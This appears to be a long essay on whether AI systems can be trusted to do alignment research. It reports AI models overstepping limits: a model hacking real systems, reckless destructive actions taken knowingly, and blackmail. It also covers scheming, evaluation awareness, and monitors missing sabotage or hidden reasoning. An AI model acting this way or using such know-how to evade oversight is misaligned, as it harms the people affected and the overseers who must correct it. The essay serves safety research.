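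In one respect the episode supports the step-by-step case. The failure appeared in a model that people could still stop, and the remedy seems to work. Adding more alignment tasks from midway through training lowered the average score for biased reasoning from 5.2 to 2.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But Anthropic got its warning from a configuration mistake, and it did not find one of the January incidents until August. A monitor designed to catch sabotage and recklessness flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the attack, because the model's written reasoning led it to judge that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

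### Does original research require a dangerous mind?

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a step-by-step case well before any of this evidence existed, in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (Karnofsky, 2022). He used what he calls nearcasting, which means asking what to do if transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. He imagined a leading company, Magma, with between six months and two years before a less careful rival catches up. Magma might cause a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system, but if it holds back, the rival might cause one instead. Using early AI systems for alignment research helps with both dangers, since Magma can then build stronger systems more safely and share its methods with competitors.

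Karnofsky also relays an argument that the steps could stay small even if progress came suddenly. A company that stumbled on a very powerful algorithm could run it with little computing power to get a system only slightly ahead of its supervisors. He found this plausible and knew of no good counter-argument. He expected much to depend on whether AI systems with different abilities and incentives could check one another without colluding.

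In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky added that aligning a roughly human-level system might turn out to be easy, though he thought it might also be "fiendishly hard". He argued that a model trained on vast amounts of human text already has the concept of doing what a supervisor hopes for. A little reinforcement learning might be enough to make it act that way, especially if deceiving the supervisor is too difficult to be worthwhile. His hope depended on the models of the time having had very little reinforcement learning, and he correctly guessed that this would change for the worse. Leike's results provide evidence on what Karnofsky could only guess at. Bad behaviour did appear as reinforcement learning grew, and much of it was then fixed with little effort.

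Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks even a very gentle way of training an AI to do alignment research would probably be dangerous. He and Karnofsky debated a hypothetical case, which Karnofsky described in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). In it, a company trains a model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3 to predict text, until it has the raw ability to do an alignment researcher's job. The company then uses about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it imitate one researcher, Alice. Karnofsky chose this set-up because it looked unusually safe, since a faithful copy of Alice would be no more dangerous than Alice.

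The model can easily predict Alice while her work is routine, for example while she examines one artificial neuron after another. Once she has finished with the neurons and has no plan for what to do next, the model has to do something like what she does in order to predict her. She asks what she is really trying to achieve, looks for a more general understanding of the problem and removes obstacles. Soares thinks original research is impossible without such habits. A model that lacks them will produce text that looks like Alice's work but makes no progress. The same habits are also useful for almost any goal, including seizing power.

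Soares expects restraint to be much harder to learn. Alice does not murder strangers for their money, but neither would someone who secretly planned to conquer the world, because it would be a poor first step. A model can therefore predict her behaviour very well while being wrong about the reasons for it. Original research then takes the model far from anything in its training. If it pursues its goals badly there, it can notice the lack of progress and adjust, but nothing comparable corrects a flaw in its restraint. A mind that keeps asking what it really wants may also change its answer. Soares was about 85% confident in this picture.

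Karnofsky finds Soares's view plausible but much less likely than Soares does. He thinks an AI could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and never seriously reconsidering its goals. He also thinks a realistic amount of training might be enough to prevent an AI from taking obviously terrible actions, which is easier than getting it to share human values. He says this is a judgement call and that he could imagine becoming about 70% confident in Soares's view after more thought.

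Karnofsky and Soares tried to say what would change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should update if an AI trained by roughly current methods became the main contributor to papers that seriously engage with alignment, while still seeming silly in important ways and showing little sign of reflecting on its aims. Karnofsky would update if AI often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares doubted they would agree about which papers counted. Anthropic's automated researchers have not settled this, because they mostly refined published methods. The Mythos 5 incident partly supports each view. The model worked around one obstacle after another, and its restraint gave way in an unfamiliar setting, which looks a lot like what Soares described. But Anthropic found no goal beyond the exercise and no attempt to hide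 anything.

### A first test with no second try

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a merely human-level AI could not solve alignment and would admit as much if it were honest. They write that the job needs an AI smarter than humanity's geniuses, and that you "can't trust an AI like that, before you've solved the alignment problem". On this view, Leike's target of an AI about as good as his own team is either too weak to solve alignment or no longer as modest as he described.

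MIRI's case also depends on how many attempts are possible. Scientists can usually retry as often as they like, but Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that alignment has to work on the "first critical try", when the system is powerful enough that a failure would kill everyone. Earlier successes all come from systems that could not have taken over, and such a system might behave well because it is aligned or because it is waiting until it can take over.

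Joshua Clymer, lead author of *Safety Cases*, disputes both parts in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025). He finds AI takeover plausible but thinks the book's arguments are compatible with any probability from 10% to 90%. He also does not think anyone needs an AI smarter than the geniuses. Ten thousand copies of a very good researcher, each running at ten times human speed, would do more than 8,000 researcher-years of work every month. Clymer acknowledges that some research has to happen in sequence, and each copy would do only ten months of thinking in a month, but he suggests that the AI systems could help arrange a pause.

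Clymer argues that the first AI researcher only has to follow instructions on research tasks that would take a human expert about a year; it does not have to be safe with unlimited power. Developers could ask it to build a successor that they can trust with two-year tasks, and so on, until the later systems follow instructions almost everywhere. He calls this a "basin of instruction following". A one-year system could train a two-year one by using many copies to grade each piece of work, or by asking it to forecast historical events and withholding the outcomes. No system would face a sudden jump to unfamiliar tasks, because taking over at any step would mean disobeying instructions on a task much like those in training. Clymer concedes that the plan fails if the early AI systems doing this research scheme by default, and he regards whether they will as an open question.

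One reader replied that Claude still cheats on one-hour programming tasks. Developers can catch much of that automatically, but they have no automatic check on whether a proposed change would make an AI easier or harder to oversee. The hacking incidents raise another difficulty for Clymer, because they show that a task can resemble the training tasks in every way the developer thought of and still differ in a way that matters. The models were doing a familiar kind of exercise, and the only change was that the internet was real. Anthropic suspects that training mostly in simulations had made the models too ready to assume they were in one.

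In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith treats the same difficulty as a problem of generalising without room for mistakes. Developers can safely test an AI only where going rogue would not succeed, but it must behave well the first time going rogue would succeed. He divides the problem into four parts. First, the AI must follow instructions in the safe cases. Second, it must not be faking when it does. Third, developers must know enough about how its behaviour generalises to predict what it will do in the dangerous cases. Fourth, their instructions for those cases must rule out going rogue. A good record mainly helps with the first part. Experiments on safe cases can also help with the third, but only if the AI is not distorting the results.

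### Whether later systems repair earlier mistakes

Even a reliable method can fail when it is used many times in a row. Ten independent safety verdicts that are each 95% reliable have only about a 60% chance of all being right. To raise that chance to 95%, each verdict would have to be about 99.5% reliable. Karnofsky similarly argues that if safety depends on a balance between the AI systems and whatever holds them in check, every round brings a new risk that the balance will fail. He hoped that AI would at some point find a more decisive solution, so that the rounds could stop.

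The 60% figure assumes that an error at any step is permanent, which may be too pessimistic. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny describe a possible "Basin of Good Deference", in which the first trusted systems are aligned and wise enough to work on making their successors more so, and small flaws shrink with each generation. Suppose, for illustration, that each new system has a 5% chance of picking up a serious flaw, but that a flawed system has a 50% chance of producing a sound successor. The tenth system then has about a 91% chance of being sound. If the chance of repair is only 10%, that falls to about 73%.

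Whether a flaw can be repaired depends on what kind it is. An honest but overconfident system may accept correction. A scheming system has reason to pass on its goals, so its chance of producing a sound successor could be close to zero. When mistakes come from a shared assumption, the ten verdicts are more likely to be all right or all wrong, which can raise the chance of all ten being right above 60%. But a successor with its predecessor's blind spot is less able to notice the mistake. No later system can repair anything if an earlier one has already taken over.

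Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like this basin exists but is unsure how hard it is to get into. He guesses that AI systems that start well inside it would have a more than 90% chance of managing the risks, given perhaps a month's lead over other dangers. Most of the difficulty would then be in choosing the first systems to trust.

### What a developer could test before handoff

Greenblatt and Stastny mostly assume that developers have dealt with scheming by other means, because a schemer could pass their tests. They then ask whether an honest AI would do good work that nobody can check. They want the AI to roughly match the competence and judgement of the best human safety researchers. They think the judgement of any of several prominent people, including Soares, would probably be enough, even though these people disagree enormously.

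Developers could try the AI on fields that people understand better than alignment, as Carlsmith suggests. They could also check whether it can reproduce unpublished work by organisations such as MIRI. Long trials on real alignment projects could be combined with exams on narrower skills. Developers could also set traps that offer the AI an easy way to get a high score by doing something it shouldn't.

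The most informative experiments would measure how well good behaviour generalises. Developers would train models with deliberately poor supervision on short tasks, then judge them with much better supervision on longer ones. Repeating this at many levels might show how quickly performance falls as tasks become harder to check, and so how far to trust the AI on tasks that no one can check. The length of the tasks may be manageable. If the AI will work unsupervised for some months at 50 times human speed, a trial a fifth as long would still cover several years of human work. But people might need many months, or years, to judge the result.

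Greenblatt and Stastny would hand off to AI systems only a little above the minimum ability needed for the job, because more capable systems are more likely to scheme and are harder for people to supervise in training. Waiting for a faster system would save little time. AI researchers at the level of top human experts might already run more than 30 times faster than people, and the humans preparing the handoff would need at least a few months either way. Once trusted, those AI researchers could decide for themselves whether to build something stronger. But the minimum may be high. If the job requires learning from experience as efficiently as the best people do, an AI that learns that efficiently might quickly become superhuman just by training on far more data.

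They expect such tests to give a decent signal for improving the systems, but not high levels of assurance. Developers cannot rehearse the most dangerous parts of the job, such as building a smarter AI, and can only test at a smaller scale. Many of the tests rely on human judgement in fields where that judgement is poor. Repeated attempts to pass the tests will also tend to produce systems that are good at passing them. Having a few years to do this work would help a great deal, and Greenblatt expects "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months. In that case, they would hand off once their best guess was that doing so beat the alternatives, which he warns could still be extremely risky.

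## Could a proof or a look inside the model settle it?

A scheming AI can pass any behavioural test by behaving well until the test is over. People who distrust such tests tend to hope for either a mathematical proof, which would also cover situations nobody tested, or a look at the model's internal computations, which might show why it behaved well.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system. A self-driving car that fails on average once per million miles has about a 37% chance of covering a million miles without a failure, so 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than that would take about three million failure-free miles. Even then, the result holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to self-driving cars.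 The paper also gives the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

### What a guarantee is made of

Their proposal, guaranteed-safe AI, combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. The specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. The verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

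Consider a hospital pump that feeds a painkiller into a patient's blood, with a neural network choosing the dose every minute. (The numbers here are invented.) The specification is that the drug's concentration never exceeds 10 units. In the world model, the body clears at least 2% of the drug each minute, and a dose of d raises the concentration by d. If the concentration is now x, a minute later it is at most

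0.98x + d

If x is at most 10 and the dose is at most 0.2, the result is at most 9.8 + 0.2 = 10. A patient who starts below the limit therefore always stays below it. The verifier only has to show that no dose exceeds 0.2, and an engineer can ensure that without understanding the network, by adding a few lines of code that cap the dose before it reaches the pump.

Engineers routinely write specifications like this for controllers. The usual objections concern the proof's assumptions and its specification. A patient with failing kidneys might clear only 1% of the drug per minute, and the concentration could then climb towards 20, twice the limit, even though the proof is valid. The specification may also be wrong, since even a pump that never delivers any drug would meet this one.

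An engineer can make the world model more cautious, for example by allowing for patients who clear as little as 0.5% per minute. But the cap then falls to 0.05, and most patients get a quarter of the dose they could safely have. Another option is to include the model's own unreliability in the guarantee. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues note, the guarantee holds over n steps with probability at least

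(1 − ε)ⁿ

A week contains 10,080 minutes. If ε is one in a million, the guarantee holds for the whole week with about 99% probability. If the proof is the same but ε is one in ten thousand, that probability falls to about 36%.

The pump's cap worked because a dose is a single number and small doses cannot cause an overdose. An AI research assistant reads papers, runs experiments and proposes ways to train its successor, and no similar cap separates its safe proposals from its dangerous ones.

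Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a simpler case, a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed. The specification could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but then the verifier would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs, which is hard if the chatbot is a black box. Developers could also use a proxy for harm that is easier to define, but a capable system might satisfy the proxy and do harm anyway.

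Automated alignment research has a worse problem, because the harm that matters most would come from the successor. The world model would have to predict how a training method shapes a much more capable system, which is what the research was supposed to find out. As Pachocki acknowledges, there is no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and without one the proof would have to assume its most important premise.

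Dalrymple and colleagues dispute the complaint that the world is too complicated to model. They argue that an AI that could threaten humanity would have to carry out complicated plans very reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But this only shows that such a model could exist inside the AI. People have to audit the model used in the proof, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and interpretable. They also reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage because reviewers can challenge assumptions they can see, though the assumptions may still be false.

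They expect AI to help with specifications by suggesting drafts, criticising them and finding cases where two drafts disagree. Finding disagreements looks especially useful, since people would only have to judge those cases. It would not reveal a harm that every draft had missed.

The size of modern networks is also an obstacle, but developers can sometimes avoid it, as with the dose cap. They could have AI write ordinary code to replace parts of a network, or use interpretability tools to extract the algorithm a network has learned and turn it into code that a verifier can handle. The hardware needs checking too, because attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines running them.

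### Proofs that nobody has to read

In 2024, proving even simple properties of software took a lot of highly specialised work. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped AI could do much of it, and in mathematics it now can. Claude turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

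A formal proof spells out every logical step, so it can be far too long for anyone to read. But the program that checks it can be as short as a few hundred lines, and people can inspect that instead. The check works whether or not the AI that found the proof was honest and whether or not anyone could follow the AI's reasoning, so a checked proof is about the strongest evidence available to a developer who cannot trust an AI researcher.

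People still have to understand the statement being proved. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. If someone typed 3 instead of 2, the computer could accept a valid proof of a weaker theorem.

Some useful claims about AI safety can take this form. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips with a provable kill switch. A proof that a test environment had no route to the internet might have prevented the Claude hacking incidents, if it covered the configuration actually in use. Guarantees like these limit what a misaligned system can do, but they don't show that the system is aligned.

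Nobody can yet give a proof checker the statement "this system is aligned", because nobody has a formal definition of what developers and users intend, or of reliably pursuing it, that covers everything an open-ended system might do. Researchers could try to prove something narrower, such as that a network never produces any output on a forbidden list. For a large network, even that may be false, since a single bizarre input that produces a forbidden output would disprove it. If it were proved, the proof would still cover only the dangers that someone had thought to list.

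Carlsmith is especially optimistic about automating alignment research that people can check by formal methods or experiment. But choosing the right theorem is still conceptual work. For example, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorem about debate depends on a stability condition, so its usefulness depends on how realistic that condition is.

Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has become much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He finds current models more aligned than he expected and is optimistic about using AI to help oversee AI.

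This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 paper, which argued that the main alternatives to guaranteed safety were inadequate. But predicting that things will probably go well is different from setting a standard for deployment. A bridge with a 5% chance of collapse would probably stand, but that chance is more than ten times the rate at which modern bridges fail over a decade. Stuart Russell, another co-author, also thinks safe AI is possible, but Transformer quotes him as saying that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer".

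### Looking for motives inside the model

A specification about what an AI believes would need a way to read its beliefs, which interpretability might eventually provide. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that a more capable model can act aligned more convincingly during a test, but it is less clear that it can also get better at not thinking about the test while doing so. Behavioural checks should therefore get harder as models improve, but he sees no fundamental reason why internal checks must.

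In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei set a target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability will not reliably find deception, though he valued it as one safeguard among several. Both could be right, because a tool could find most of a model's problems and still miss a goal that the model was hiding.

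Anthropic already uses internal evidence when it releases a model. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Its interpretability work indicated that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. Anthropic released the model anyway. There were therefore signs of recklessness before the later hacking incidents. Internal evidence had revealed part of the problem, but there was no agreed threshold at which it would have stopped the release.

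Anthropic's *System Card* for the next version, Mythos 5.1, put its analyses of the model's internals in a chapter on how reliable the rest of the alignment assessment was. The internal evidence helps Anthropic decide how far to trust its behavioural tests but does not replace them.

In the November assessment of Mythos 5.2, for example, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant the internal readings connected this awareness to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the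 behaviour better or worse.

The 43% is hard to interpret without that information. Suppose the model misbehaved in 1% of all audits, and never in the 43% where it was reacting to the test. The rate in the remaining audits would then be about 1.8%, which is worse, but not drastically. But the scenarios that most tempt the model to misbehave may also look most like tests. If so, the most important audits would be the least informative, and an average would hide this. Anthropic could learn more by suppressing the model's internal awareness of being tested and rerunning the same scenarios. Leike's team used a similar approach to try to find out whether Opus 4.5's good scores depended on its suspicion that it was being tested.

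Someone then has to combine all this evidence into an overall judgment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that undetected severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker claims. The alignment assessment and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with adversarially designed training, and an examination of how the current models were trained, each make it "somewhat unlikely".

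Four modest pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they are fairly independent. These may not be, because Anthropic's confidence in its earlier models presumably came partly from earlier versions of the same assessment. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment remains low, but describes the company's risk ratings as ultimately "a function of vibes".

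### When the search finds nothing

Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming. They have a detector that catches 90% of the schemers they planted and never raises a false alarm, and it finds nothing. If it works equally well on natural schemers, the chance that the model is scheming falls to

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

If it catches only 30% of natural schemers, the chance is still about 15%. The developers would see the same clean result in both cases. To know which figure to believe, they would need to measure the detection rate for natural schemers, which requires natural schemers they have already identified by some other means.

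The way researchers plant flaws gives some reason to expect planted flaws to differ from accidental ones. In one experiment Hubinger describes, his team trained a model on synthetic documents about an AI that panders to its reward model, the system that scores behaviour during training. The team then trained the model to show some of the traits in the documents, and it picked up the others without further training. A flaw planted this way matches a description the model has already read. An accidental flaw may be spread across many habits, with no single concept for an investigator to look for.

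Natural flaws may also change as models improve. Hubinger says the misaligned characters found so far were easy to detect. Their bad intentions appeared in their written reasoning, and some of their behaviour, such as blackmail, seemed to come from fiction about AI. He expects more capable models to draw on their own predictions of how a real superintelligence would act, and a character based on those predictions could be much harder to detect.

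He worries most about extensive training on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, because it rewards gathering resources and influence. It might produce an agent with lasting goals of its own, rather than a character borrowed from text. Developers had done little such training when he wrote the essay in late 2025. A detector calibrated on borrowed characters might miss such an agent.

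Hubinger proposes building better practice targets, including models whose misalignment only interpretability can reveal. He also wants developers to monitor a model's internals throughout training so that they can correct problems early. This could make models safer, but it would make the monitoring results weaker evidence of safety. If developers keep adjusting the training until the detector finds nothing, they may end up with a model whose flaws it cannot detect. To check for such flaws, they would need another method they had never used to guide training, as Chen and colleagues had with Petri.

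### Less to read in the written reasoning

Reading a model's chain of thought is easier than inspecting its internals. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) described this as a unique opportunity for safety, because the reasoning is in ordinary language and people can check it for an intention to misbehave. The paper also warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed and that the opportunity might be fragile.

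The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tracked this in its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that help monitors catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

One of their measures is how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working, with difficulty measured by how long the problem would take a strong competition student. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best of the models tested earlier reached only about 6 minutes.

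Written reasoning is most informative when a model cannot do the task without it. A research project that takes days is still far beyond the 40-minute level, so the text probably reveals a good deal about how a model does one. It reveals less about individual judgements, such as which result to trust or which explanation to pursue, because many of those are much easier than a 40-minute problem. Automated monitors lose the same information, because developers typically have one AI review both another's actions and the text it uses to plan them, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).
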